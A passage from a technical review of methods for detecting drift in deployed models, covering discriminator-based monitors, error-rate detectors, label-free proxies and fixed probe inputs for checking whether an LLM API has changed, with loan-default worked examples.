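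Tests also differ in how much weight they give a change that affects only a few applicants. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic, 2026) orders several kernel distances by this property. One compares the two relationships without weighting inputs by how often they occur. Another computes the MMD between the two distributions of Y at each x and averages over applicants. A third compares joint distributions after giving both the same distribution of inputs, which smooths the differences further. A sharp rise in defaults among 1% of applicants therefore contributes more to the first distance than to the others, but the estimate is least reliable for those applicants because the lender has few records of them.

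The same methods can test whether a model's stated probabilities are correct, as well as whether the input-output relationship has changed. Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, compare two outcomes that share one set of inputs. In the lender's case, the first would be whether the borrower actually defaulted, and the second would be a simulated outcome, drawn at random using the model's stated probability of default. If the scores are correct, real and simulated defaults are equally common among applicants with similar scores. Applied to an image classifier, the test detected that the stated probabilities were wrong and showed an improvement after recalibration. The test needs no reference sample, but it would miss a change in P(Y|X) that left the average default rate at each score unchanged.

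### Two classifiers and two kinds of alarm

Oda turns the pooled data into a monitor that reports which kind of change has occurred. It uses mutual information, the average amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With Z again marking the window, and half the records from each, the identity is

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X).

The term on the left measures how well complete records identify their window. On the right, I(Z; X) is the information about the window that comes from the inputs alone, and I(Z; Y | X) is what the outcome adds once the input is known. I(Z; Y | X) is zero exactly when the relationship is the same in both windows for the inputs that occur in both.

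To estimate the terms, Oda trains two classifiers, or discriminators, to guess the window. One receives X and the other receives X and Y. The loss for each record is −ln q, where q is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct window, so always answering "50%" costs ln 2, or about 0.693. Writing L_X and L_XY for the two average losses, the estimates are

I(Z; X) ≈ ln 2 − L_X and I(Z; Y | X) ≈ L_X − L_XY.

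The sign product gives the most extreme result. The inputs have the same distribution under Y = X₁X₂ and Y = −X₁X₂, so the first term is 0. The inputs and Y together determine which rule applied, so the second term is ln 2. These values assume ideal classifiers, but a logistic regression on X₁, X₂ and Y would give an estimate near zero, because it would need their product as an extra input to detect the change. Oda observes that weak discriminators tend to underestimate the second term, so missing a change is the more likely error.

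Real outcomes are much less informative. In the loan book, doubling the share of applicants with high debts makes the two terms 0.024 and 0. Raising the default rate of those applicants from 12% to 22% makes them 0 and 0.0018. The 0.0018 is so small because most applicants are unaffected and most of those affected still repay. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of which year it came from.

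The monitor reports a real drift if the estimate of I(Z; Y | X) is both statistically clear and above a minimum size, a virtual drift if only I(Z; X) is large, and incomparable windows if I(Z; X) exceeds 90% of ln 2. Otherwise it reports nothing. I(Z; X) and I(Z; Y | X) cannot add up to more than ln 2, so when the inputs alone almost identify the window, I(Z; Y | X) must be small whether or not the relationship has changed. Oda's companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026), concludes that a small value is inconclusive in this case and that the monitor should defer its decision.

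Oda excludes columns such as dates and running record numbers from the inputs, because they would separate any two windows and make I(Z; X) large even if nothing had changed. The identifiers that set off column-by-column alarms in the Trendyol table could have the same effect.

### Results on a small benchmark

Oda tested the monitor on four families of simulated streams, with ten runs of each. Every stream had 20,000 records. After the first 10,000, the labelling rule changed in the SEA and STAGGER streams, and only the inputs changed in the third family. Nothing changed in the fourth. The baselines included D3, which trains a classifier on the inputs only, and several detectors that track a model's errors.

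| Monitor | False alarms | Missed changes | Correct diagnosis | Delay in records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% in SEA | 50% | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 50% | 21–660 |
| EDDM | 100% | – | – | – |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 50% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | All rule changes | 50% | 1,000 |
| WATCH, reimplemented | 20% | 60% in SEA | 100% | 34–5,506 |
| Two discriminators | 0% | 0% | 100% | 500–1,650 |

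As Oda acknowledges, the diagnosis column is somewhat unfair to the baselines, because they are not presented as diagnostic methods. Oda counts an alarm from an error-based detector as advice to retrain and one from D3 as a report of changed inputs. D3 detected only changed inputs, so its 50% probably includes the rule changes it missed.

Oda also tried to adjust each baseline so that it gave no false alarms on a separate set of unchanged streams. No setting achieved this for DDM or EDDM, and Page-Hinkley, once adjusted, missed every SEA change. The comparison therefore does not depend on poor default settings, but it is small. Zero false alarms in 40 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%, and zero in the ten unchanged streams is consistent with a rate of up to about 31%. Oda, the sole author, designed both the monitor and the benchmark.

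WATCH (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) is the closest competing method. It runs a conformal martingale on scores that include the outcome, and weights earlier records so that a moderate shift in the inputs does not count as a changed relationship. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. Oda ran his own version on five streams of each kind. It detected the STAGGER changes after 34 to 51 records and the input shifts after 55 to 103, much faster than the two discriminators, which must collect a block of data first. But it missed three of the five SEA changes, and on two of the five unchanged streams it raised a false alarm at every threshold Oda tried. These figures come from a reimplementation, and WATCH also adapts its predictions to mild shifts, which the benchmark did not score.

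On INSECTS, a benchmark of insect recordings made at controlled temperatures, Oda's monitor detected all five documented changes and classified each as a mixture of changed inputs and a changed relationship. The estimates of I(Z; Y | X) ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. The smallest is about 70 times the value for the loan book, so success on INSECTS is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform when outcomes are as noisy as loan defaults.

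When outcomes arrive late, the monitor takes longer to detect a changed relationship but not changed inputs, because detecting changed inputs does not require labels. It detected a changed relationship after 1,300 records with immediate labels, 2,300 with labels that arrived 1,000 records late, and 3,300 with labels that arrived 2,000 records late. A lender that waits twelve months for outcomes could therefore detect a change in its applicants almost immediately, but would detect a changed default rate at least a year late.

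A final experiment tested whether the diagnosis was useful. After each alarm, each policy in the table either retrained the model or left it alone.

| Policy | Accuracy, SEA | Accuracy, STAGGER | Accuracy, changed inputs | Labels spent on changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 86.7% | 60.4% | 89.4% | 0 |
| Retrain after every alarm | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.6% | 2,000 |
| Retrain once, at the known change | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.4% | 0 |
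| Retrain only if the relationship changed | 91.7% | 86.2% | 89.4% | 0 |

The policy that followed the diagnosis saved 2,000 labels but lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. All the policies used the same alarms, so the experiment shows the value of the diagnosis, not of earlier detection. The saving also depended on the model already being accurate on the new inputs. If it had extrapolated badly, retraining would have helped even though P(Y|X) had not changed, and leaving the model alone after virtual drift would have been a mistake.

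### Charts of coefficients and residuals

Manufacturers faced a version of this problem long before machine learning, because the quality of a process sometimes depends on a relationship, such as how an instrument's reading rises with the true quantity, rather than on a single measurement. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (Forcina, Lepore and Paynabar, 2026) traces this field, known as profile monitoring, to a 2000 paper by Kang and Albin. That paper proposed a direct strategy, which refits the relationship to each new sample and tracks the coefficients, and an indirect one, which keeps the original fit and tracks the residuals.

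For a straight line, the fitted slope is Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). Dividing by the variance turns the covariance into a measure of the relationship. If Y = 0.8X + ε and the variance of X doubles from 1 to 2, the covariance rises from 0.8 to 1.6 and a covariance-based monitor may raise an alarm, but the slope stays at 0.8. In the slope flip, the slope changes from 0.8 to −0.8. With 100 records in the window, its standard error is about 0.06, so the flip would be obvious. A chart of the residuals' variance would also detect the flip, but a chart of their average would miss it.

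This protection against changes in the inputs depends on the model having the right form. Suppose Y = X² and X is normal with variance 1. The best straight line has slope 0 when the mean of X is 0 and slope 2 when the mean is 1, so a shift in the inputs looks like a changed relationship. The logistic regression that Barboza and colleagues refitted to each window probably had this problem. A model that is too simple can also miss a real change. In the sign product example, regressing Y on X₁ and X₂ gives zero coefficients and the same residual variance before and after the change.

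Forcina and colleagues apply the direct strategy to data in which every input and outcome is a curve. Their example is a diesel engine with a catalyst that stores nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The engine periodically regenerates the catalyst by burning a richer fuel mixture. The outcome is the air-to-fuel ratio over two seconds, and the inputs are five other curves, including engine speed and boost pressure. Their model has 1,140 coefficients, but each regeneration yields only 203 measurements of the outcome, too few to refit the model.

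Their chart therefore refits the model after every event to all the events so far, weighting each event 5% less than the one after it. The latest 14 events carry about half the total weight. A penalty keeps the fitted coefficient curves smooth. The chart then reduces the coefficients to principal components. It tracks Hotelling's T² on the components it keeps and the reconstruction error on the rest, so it can also detect changes there. After an alarm, splitting the statistic by input indicates which part of the relationship has changed.

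In simulations with one, three and five input curves, this chart detected changes sooner than one based on residuals, especially when the changes were small. Part of the advantage comes from accumulating evidence over time rather than from tracking coefficients, because the residual chart evaluated each event separately. Forcina and colleagues did not compare their chart with one that accumulates residuals. With a single input, an older method that does accumulate evidence did about as well when a coefficient changed, once they had tuned it. Their method for finding the input responsible for a change became less accurate as the number of inputs grew.

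On the engine data, the chart raised an alarm at the tenth of 20 faulty events and traced it to the average air-fuel curve and the effect of boost pressure. The residual chart crossed its limit only once. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The recordings all came from faulty events, so Forcina and colleagues made the "normal" ones by replacing the faulty stretch of each curve with values from a fitted model. Some of what the chart detected may therefore be the difference between real and generated curves. The alarm may also have been due to chance, since the chart was set to allow one false alarm per 100 events on average, or roughly a 10% chance of one within any ten events. The statistic kept rising after the alarm, however, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The fault is visible in the air-fuel ratio alone, so the chart was mainly useful for the clue it gave about the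 cause.

### Detectors that follow the error rate

The simplest way to use outcomes is to record whether each prediction was wrong, with e_t = 1 if prediction t was an error and e_t = 0 if it was correct. Error-stream detectors test for a rise in the average of e_t. They differ in how they define the earlier average and how they accumulate evidence of a rise.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate p over all t records so far and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/t). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest, and signals drift when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by three times the stored s. If a model has been wrong 10% of the time and the rate jumps to 20%, DDM needs about 240 more records to signal the jump after 1,000 records of history, and about 640 more after 10,000, because the old records dilute the new errors. An early run with few errors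 by chance can also set the stored values too low, so that ordinary results later trigger a drift signal.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, has no fixed reference. It keeps a window of recent errors, tries different ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part, and signals drift if their averages differ by more than a statistical bound allows. It then drops the older part. Page-Hinkley detectors add up the excess errors. In the version that Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) analyse in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, the running total is

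S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − p₀ − δ),

where p₀ is the normal error rate and δ is a small tolerance. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold b. If the error rate rises by Δ and stays there, this takes about b / (Δ − δ) records. With b = 50 and δ = 0.01, a rise of 33 percentage points takes about 156 records to detect.

All of these detectors can respond to changed inputs, because the overall error rate averages the error rates for each kind of applicant, weighted by how many of each kind apply. If the lender used its scores to make yes-or-no forecasts, it would predict repayment for everyone in the loan book, and its error rate would equal the default rate. That rate rises by the same amount under covariate shift and concept drift. The two sequences of errors have the same distribution, so no detector that uses only errors can distinguish them. In Oda's benchmark, every error-based detector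 that could be set to give no false alarms still responded to the streams in which only the inputs changed. But the inputs can also change without an alarm if the new applicants are no harder to predict than the old ones.

### Models that adapt before the alarm

These calculations assume that the model stays wrong after the change. Many systems that process data streams keep learning as labels arrive, and Minato and colleagues show that this learning can remove the evidence a detector needs. They studied the Adaptive Random Forest, a group of ten decision trees that learn from each new record. Each tree has its own ADWIN detector, which replaces the tree if its errors rise. A separate monitor tracks the whole forest's errors to alert human operators. The setup assumes that each true label arrives before the next prediction.

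In the main simulation, two normally distributed inputs determined the label, and at one moment the boundary between the classes moved. A larger move caused a larger initial jump in the error rate. With a Page-Hinkley-type monitor at b = 25, detection did not simply improve with the size of the jump:

| Initial jump in the error rate | Share of changes detected |
|---|---|
| Below 11 percentage points | 0% |
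| About 33 points | 92% |
| 50 points | 4% |

Small jumps produced too little evidence to reach the alarm threshold, b. After the largest jumps, the forest adapted so quickly that the errors stopped before the accumulated evidence reached b. At b = 50, the monitor detected fewer than 1% of changes of any size. At b = 8, it reliably detected jumps above 15 points but gave too many false alarms once the data contained ordinary noise. At b = 25, many alarms came after the forest had started to replace its trees.

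Minato and colleagues replayed the streams with parts of the forest disabled to find out what had removed the errors. Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors, and replacing the first tree accounted for 0.7%. Replacing trees still affected detection near the threshold. With b = 50 and a jump of 33 points, the monitor detected none of 100 changes with the normal forest, 18 when the forest could replace only one tree, and 49 when it could replace none.

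The effect is specific to detectors that accumulate evidence. An external ADWIN missed fewer than 5% of jumps above 30 points when it checked for drift as often as the forest's own detectors did. But in the software library that Minato and colleagues used, the external detector checks only every 32 records by default. When combined with a forest that checked after every record, it missed more than half of the jumps above 35 points because of these settings, not because of a limit of the method.

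Minato and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated financial series. Page-Hinkley detected 932 of 1,080 changes when it monitored a single tree without drift detectors, and none when it monitored the adaptive forest. On a real INSECTS stream with one gradual change, the monitor instead raised too many alarms with the forest, 86 compared with 7 for the single tree. The forest had a substantial error rate even in normal conditions and often replaced trees needlessly, and each untrained replacement made a burst of mistakes. Minato and colleagues note that SEA, a standard benchmark, produces jumps of at most 21 points, which may be why earlier comparisons did not reveal the missed detections. They tested mostly abrupt changes and only tree-based models, so it is unknown whether neural networks that update continuously behave the same way.

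A missed alarm is less harmful if the model has already recovered, but the operators still need to know that the relationship changed, for example because the lender's reserves or its other models depend on the old relationship. Removing the forest's drift detectors restored detection but lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points after the most severe change. An operator might avoid that loss by using the adaptive model for predictions and having the detector monitor the errors of a frozen copy run on the same records. Minato and colleagues did not test this arrangement. The conditional tests and Oda's two discriminators avoid the problem because they compare inputs with true outcomes without using the deployed model's errors.

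## Monitoring when true outcomes are late or missing

A lender that has to wait a year for outcomes still has the applications, the scores and the model. Several methods use these to estimate whether the model has become less accurate. As proved earlier, none of them can detect a change in P(Y|X) if the model and P(X) stay the same, so each assumes something about P(Y|X). Other methods obtain a few true outcomes, or early signs of them, before the rest arrive.

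### The model's own confidence

Confidence-based performance estimation treats the model's stated probabilities as correct. If the model forecasts repayment for an applicant with a 12% probability of default, the forecast has a 12% chance of being wrong. When the model always forecasts the more probable result, its estimated error rate over N applicants is

(1/N) Σ_i min(p_i, 1 − p_i),

where p_i is the stated probability that applicant i will default. In the loan book, the estimate is 4% in the reference year, and it rises correctly to 6% when the share of applicants with high debts doubles. Unlike a statistical distance, it expresses the effect of the new inputs in units that matter to the lender. But when the default rate for high debts rises from 12% to 22% instead, the estimate stays at 4% while the actual error rate is 6%.

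The method therefore assumes that the model stays calibrated, meaning its probabilities continue to match observed frequencies. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this circular, because concept drift breaks calibration just when the operator most needs the estimate. Solozobov expects the estimates to be too optimistic in most such cases, but they can also be too pessimistic. For example, if the default rate for high debts fell to 2%, the actual error rate would be 2% but the estimate would still be 4%.

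Even when only the inputs change, the model's probabilities have to be right for each kind of applicant whose share might grow, not just on average. A model that gave every applicant a 4% probability of default would match the overall default rate in the reference year, but it would still estimate 4% after the share of applicants with high debts had doubled.

### Disagreement between models

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on inputs like those in the training data but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that the training data offers little support for many of the deployed model's predictions. For the lender, such models might disagree about applicants with larger debts than anyone had last year. They would still agree about ordinary applicants, even if those applicants had begun to default.

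In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) build a monitor called D3M on this idea. They first train a neural network whose last layer returns a normal distribution of scores for each class instead of a single score. The model's ordinary answer for input i, written ȳ_i, is the class with the highest average probability.

To calibrate the monitor, they take a batch of m inputs that the model did not train on and draw K sets of alternative answers from the score distributions. The statistic is the largest share of answers in any one set that differ from the ordinary answers:

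φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ_i 1{ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i}.

Repeating this with many batches gives the normal range of φ. After deployment, the monitor computes φ for m new inputs and raises an alarm if the value falls in, say, the top 10% of that range. It does not need the training data at this stage, which helps hospitals that cannot store patient records alongside the model.

Because only the last layer is random, the alternative answers would mostly match the ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore flatten the probabilities with an adjustable "temperature" and pick each input's answer at random and independently. The average disagreement rate is then one minus the average flattened probability of the ordinary answer, so D3M is closer to a monitor of the model's confidence than to a comparison of rival models.

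D3M was tested on three sources of data known to lower the model's accuracy: records of heart patients from different hospitals, a set of photographs called CIFAR-10.1 that closely resembles an older benchmark, and lymph-node slides from hospitals with different staining and imaging. The table gives the share of tests that raised an alarm when each test used 50 inputs and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%.

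| Monitor | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier trained to separate the samples | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the distribution-based monitors did no better than chance, while the two disagreement methods detected most of the failures. On the heart data, the classifier did best. D3M's detection rate there had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, and it fell from 38% with 10 inputs to 25% with 20. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M is noisier than the other methods and needs careful tuning. Detectron was more stable, but it needs the training data and must fine-tune a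 model during deployment.

D3M also ignored some harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to records from later half-years. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, while several distance-based monitors raised many. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the new data, performance fell and all the methods detected the change.

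The inputs changed in all of these tests. On the project's web page, Nguyen and colleagues state that disagreement tracks deterioration when a covariate shift causes the deterioration. The method would have raised the same small number of alarms on the later hospital records even if the same kinds of patients had begun to die more often.

An older method, *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021), trains a second model, the student, to predict the answers of the deployed model, the teacher. It then runs a Page-Hinkley detector on the student's mistakes. Both models are fixed functions of X, so the rate of mismatches can change only if the inputs or one of the models change. A change in P(Y|X) alone therefore cannot affect that rate, although Cerqueira and colleagues hypothesize that it will disrupt the match between the two models. STUDD could detect the software release that dropped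 the debt field, provided the student still received the full application, but fixed probe inputs test for that fault more directly.

Cerqueira and colleagues tested STUDD on 19 data streams, retraining the model with newly labelled records after each alarm. Their table shows better scores than those of a model that was never retrained in 8 streams, equal scores in 9 and worse scores in 2, although they report better predictions "in most problems". On a version of the INSECTS data with an abrupt change in the inputs, STUDD did as well as a detector that had every true label. On a stream of bicycle rentals, STUDD apparently never raised an alarm, and the model's agreement with the true labels stayed at 0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.31 when a detector monitored the model's errors using all the labels. Across the 19 streams, STUDD used fewer labels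 than the detectors that monitored errors, but the model's predictions were less accurate on average.

### Combined proxies on fraud and credit data

If each signal detects different changes, a monitor that combines several might miss fewer. Solozobov tested this in two studies from April 2026, one on fraud and the other the Lending Club study described earlier. The fraud study used 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, from a 182-day period. A simple model trained on the first 30 days scored the rest. The monitor combined the distribution of scores, the distributions of 52 inputs and the model's uncertainty. Solozobov applied it to five later 30-day windows.

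| Injected change | Windows in which the monitor detected it |
|---|---|
| Noise added to three inputs | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added to the inputs, and labels changed | 5 of 5 |
| Labels changed, inputs unchanged | 0 of 5 |

In the last condition, Solozobov relabelled a growing share of the frauds as legitimate. By the fifth window, the recorded fraud rate was 0.2% instead of 3.4%, and the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of frauds caught, was 0.008 instead of 0.142. The monitor's readings were identical to those without the change. This was certain in advance, as with the reversed outcomes in the Lending Club study, but it shows how much the model's measured performance can worsen without affecting the proxies.

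The perfect detection in the other two conditions is less impressive than it looks. Solozobov counted a change as detected if the combined score was more than 0.05 lower than in an unaltered copy of the same window, which a real operator would not have. Even without any injected change, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.29 over the five windows, partly because it also accounts for how old and incomplete the known outcomes are. The injected noise was also easy to detect, since even the weakest noise pushed the signal from the input distributions to its limit.

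In the Lending Club study, the noise that Solozobov added raised the average PSI of the inputs by as much as 1.84, but it changed the combined alarm score in only one of ten years, 2011. In 2009 and 2010, the noise pushed no additional monitor over its threshold, and from 2012 on, every monitor was over its threshold even without the noise. An operator would therefore have gained almost nothing from the combined alarm, even for a change that showed clearly in the separate measurements.

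### Explanations as an early warning

An explanation method estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the model's answer. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) tests whether changes in these estimates can give warning before a model fails. The inputs are graphs, such as a Bitcoin transaction and the transactions linked to it, and the explanation method gives each link a weight. Both the model and the explanation method stay fixed after training.

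Explanations can give warning of a failure if the model has two ways to reach the right answer. For example, it might recognise a certain type of graph by pattern A or pattern B. If A fades first, the model still answers correctly using B, but the explanations no longer give A as much weight. If B then fades too, the answers become wrong. The lead is the time between the alarm and the failure. Szandala and Raczkowski define the start of the failure as the point when the model's conformal prediction sets, designed to contain the true label 90% of the time, begin to miss it too often.

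Their main statistic measures how much weight has been lost from the kinds of link that mattered most in the reference sample:

D = (reference weight − current weight) / reference weight.

They classify links by how many connections each end has, because the same node number may refer to unrelated nodes in successive graphs. Renumbering the nodes changed the statistic by 0.69 when they tracked links by node number, but had no effect when they used their classification.

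Before running the simulations, they registered predictions for six kinds of change. They also included a control in which the background links became denser. They expected this to harm the model without changing the statistic. They ran each case 30 times.

| Change | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern A gradually loses its links | Early alarm | Median lead of 9 steps |
| The nodes of A gradually disappear | Early alarm | Median lead of 13 steps |
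| The nodes of A disappear while irrelevant links appear | Early alarm | Median lead of 8 steps |
| The links of A are rerouted through new nodes | Early alarm | Median alarm 14 steps after the failure |
| A and B collapse together | No lead | Median alarm 1 step after the failure |
| Only harmless links appear | No alarm | No alarms |
| Control: background links become denser | Failure without an alarm | Failure in all 30 runs, no alarms |

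Five of the six predictions held, but the leads varied widely. When A lost its links, 30% of runs had no early warning. The rerouting prediction failed because the new links were classified the same way as the old ones, so the weight appeared not to have moved. Szandala and Raczkowski then added a second statistic that tracks how the weight is divided among the kinds of link. It turned the late alarm into an early one, with a median lead of 8.5 steps, but they designed it after seeing the failure. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten new harmless runs.

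Comparing the graphs directly gave earlier warnings than monitoring the explanations. When Szandala and Raczkowski set each monitor's threshold to avoid alarms on the harmless change, an MMD on the number of links per node had a median lead of 8 steps across all the harmful changes, compared with 3 for the main explanation statistic. The MMD also detected the denser background links in nearly every run. The explanations add evidence that the change affects something the model uses. These warnings also depended on a change in the input distribution.

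On real Bitcoin data, the method worked when Szandala and Raczkowski introduced the change in stages, first removing highly connected transactions and then giving illicit transactions the features of legal ones. The main statistic raised an alarm in all 15 runs with the change, a median of 27 steps before accuracy fell, and in none of the 15 runs without it. The data also contain a real event, the sudden closure of a darknet market, after which the prediction sets often missed illicit transactions. The researchers had not expected early warning of a sudden event, but neither the explanation statistics nor the share of transactions that the model classed as illicit raised an alarm in any run, even after the closure.

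### When the inputs change too

Defenders of proxies can reply that experiments with fixed inputs are artificial, because real events that change the relationship, such as recessions, usually change the inputs too. The Lending Club data give this argument some support. The default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017, and the inputs differed substantially from the 2008 reference in every year.

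However, an operator could not have inferred the rise in defaults from the size of the shift in inputs or scores. Between 2013 and 2016, the average PSI of the inputs fell from 1.89 to 1.39 and the PSI of the scores fell from 1.03 to 0.70, while the default rate rose from 16% to 24%. Some of that rise may reflect a different mix of borrowers, so these figures do not measure how much P(Y|X) changed.

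In other cases, the inputs may give no sign that their relationship to the output has changed. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) notes that many detectors rely on the inputs and this relationship changing together, which isn't guaranteed. It describes a dataset of real network traffic in which equipment upgrades changed how delay and stability predicted congestion, but not the distribution of the inputs. Fraudsters may even try to keep the inputs the same, since they benefit when their transactions look ordinary.

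A proxy's usefulness depends on how often it raises an alarm with and without concept drift. Suppose the relationship changes in 10% of quarters, and the proxy raises an alarm in 80% of those quarters and 30% of the others. The probability of concept drift then rises from 10% to 23% after an alarm and falls to 3% without one. An alarm could justify reviewing recent loans early, but not retraining the model automatically. If the proxy raised alarms equally often with and without drift, it would give no information about whether the relationship had changed.

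The lender would have to estimate these rates from past quarters whose outcomes are now known. It would have only a few past changes to learn from, so the estimates would be rough. They would also apply only to future changes with similar causes. For example, estimates based on recessions would be of little use after a new bankruptcy law, which might change who defaults before it changes who applies.

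### A few true outcomes

Disagreement becomes much more informative if one of the models has learned from recent outcomes. Pham and colleagues use this idea in CDSeer, a detector developed with the telecommunications company Ericsson. It works as follows:

1. It groups the latest 1,000 inputs into clusters of similar records.
2. An expert labels one record from each cluster, and may swap it for an easier one from the same cluster.
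3. CDSeer keeps the latest 15 labels and spreads them to similar unlabelled records.
4. It trains a second model, the inspector, on the result.
5. A Page-Hinkley detector raises an alarm when the inspector and the deployed model disagree more often than before.

Because the inspector uses true labels, CDSeer can detect a change in the input-output relationship even if the inputs stay the same. It assumes that similar records have the same label. Pham and colleagues tested it on the network data and two simulated streams, in all of which P(Y|X) changed but P(X) did not. They compared it with ECHO, which requests labels for records that its model classifies with low confidence, and with a Page-Hinkley detector that used every label. Each entry gives the share of alarms that were correct, followed by the share of changes detected.

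| Data | CDSeer | ECHO | Page-Hinkley, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 71% / 100% | 14% / 100% | 100% / 50% |
| SEA | 62% / 80% | 50% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| Sine | 48% / 80% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 50% |
| Share of records labelled | 0.6% | 0.03–100% | 100% |

CDSeer detected most of the changes with very few labels, but about half of its alarms on the Sine stream were false. Each dataset contained only two changes, so these results are based on few events, even averaged over five runs. Pham and colleagues report minimums of 58.9% for correct alarms and 90% for changes detected in their text, but the minimums in their table are lower.

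The simulated streams also have clear-cut labels, whereas loan outcomes are noisy. If the default rate for borrowers with high debts rose from 12% to 22%, a random sample of 15 loans would contain an average of 0.9 defaults instead of 0.6. No method could reliably detect that change from 15 labels, so a loan audit would need a much larger sample. An expert also cannot tell today whether a new borrower will default next year. CDSeer reduces the cost of labels that someone can supply on request, but it does not shorten the wait for future outcomes.

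For those, the lender can look for early signs. Solozobov lists several that neither study tested, including customer complaints, decisions that staff override, and outcomes that arrive sooner than the rest. Complaints and overrides can reflect real errors, but they also vary with staffing and company policy. Early outcomes are more closely related to the final ones. For example, some customers report fraud within days, and some borrowers miss a payment within months.

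Suppose 30% of borrowers who eventually default have missed a payment by the third month, and everyone who misses one that early goes on to default. If 1.8% of all new borrowers have missed a payment by then, the lender predicts a final default rate of 1.8% / 30% = 6%. This assumes that the timing of defaulters' first missed payments has not changed. If 45% of eventual defaulters now miss a payment by the third month, the same 1.8% implies a final rate of only 4%, as in the reference year. The lender can check the timing on loans that are a few months older, but it cannot be sure of the final rate until the remaining outcomes arrive.

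## Fixed probe inputs that test whether the model has changed

A test on live records has to separate a change in the model from a change in the applicants. With probes, the operator chooses X and sends the same values every time, so the answers to probe x_j come from P(Ŷ | X = x_j). This distribution does not depend on who applied that week, unless the system learns from those applications. An ordinary two-sample test on the answers therefore tests the input-output relationship. If a software release drops the debt field, the scores of the lender's invented applicants with high debts fall from 12% to 2% on the first night.

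Some operators also attach a correct answer to each probe and track the model's accuracy, but this can't detect a change in the real relationship between inputs and outcomes. Suppose a lender uses last year's applications, with their known outcomes, as probes. An unchanged model gives them the same scores, which the lender compares with the same outcomes, so the accuracy stays the same even if applicants with high debts now default at 22% instead of 12%. A model correctly updated to 22% would fit the old outcomes worse than the model it replaced. The answers reflect P(Y|X) when they were collected, and only new outcomes can show that they are out of date.

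### From repeated answers to an alarm

If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, one answer per probe is enough, and any difference means that something has changed. LLMs vary for two reasons. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they usually pick each token at random. The model computes a number z_i, called a logit, for every possible token i and chooses that token with probability

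P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

The temperature T controls the randomness. As T approaches zero, the model almost always chooses the token with the highest logit.

The logits themselves also fluctuate, because the hardware that handles a request and the other requests processed in the same batch can slightly affect the model's calculations. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks. The next-token probabilities it returned varied around stable averages, so a monitor that required identical values would have raised constant false alarms.

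A probe monitor therefore needs to measure normal randomness first:

1. The operator chooses the probes and fixes the settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer.
2. The operator sends each probe several times while the system is in a state that counts as normal, and stores the answers.
3. Later, the operator sends the same probes again and computes a statistic S that measures how much the new answers differ from the old ones.
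4. The monitor runs a permutation test, which shuffles the old and new answers together, and raises an alarm if the p-value is below the threshold.

The shuffling in step 4 should stay within each probe. If answers could move between probes, the shuffled groups would contain different numbers of answers to each probe. This would add variation that the real comparison does not have and make changes harder to detect.

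The permutation test also assumes that answers are interchangeable if the model hasn't changed. But reference answers collected on one quiet night may differ from those the same model gives at a busy time of day. Spreading the reference over several days helps, as does comparing normal days with each other before setting the threshold. Frequent testing also adds false alarms. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 a year. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored live services every hour, they reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They compared adjacent windows of 24 answers, which suits sudden changes but could miss a gradual change over several months.

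### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, frame the problem as testing whether two sources of answers to the same prompts, such as a provider's service today and last month, have the same distribution. They also released a dataset of 1 million answers from five models, including watermarked versions and versions that providers had quantized (stored with less precise weights to save money).

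Their test uses MMD with a kernel based on the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two answers have different tokens. In the simplest version, the kernel counts the positions at which the tokens match. For one prompt, MMD² then becomes

MMD² = Σ_i Σ_t [p_i(t) − q_i(t)]²,

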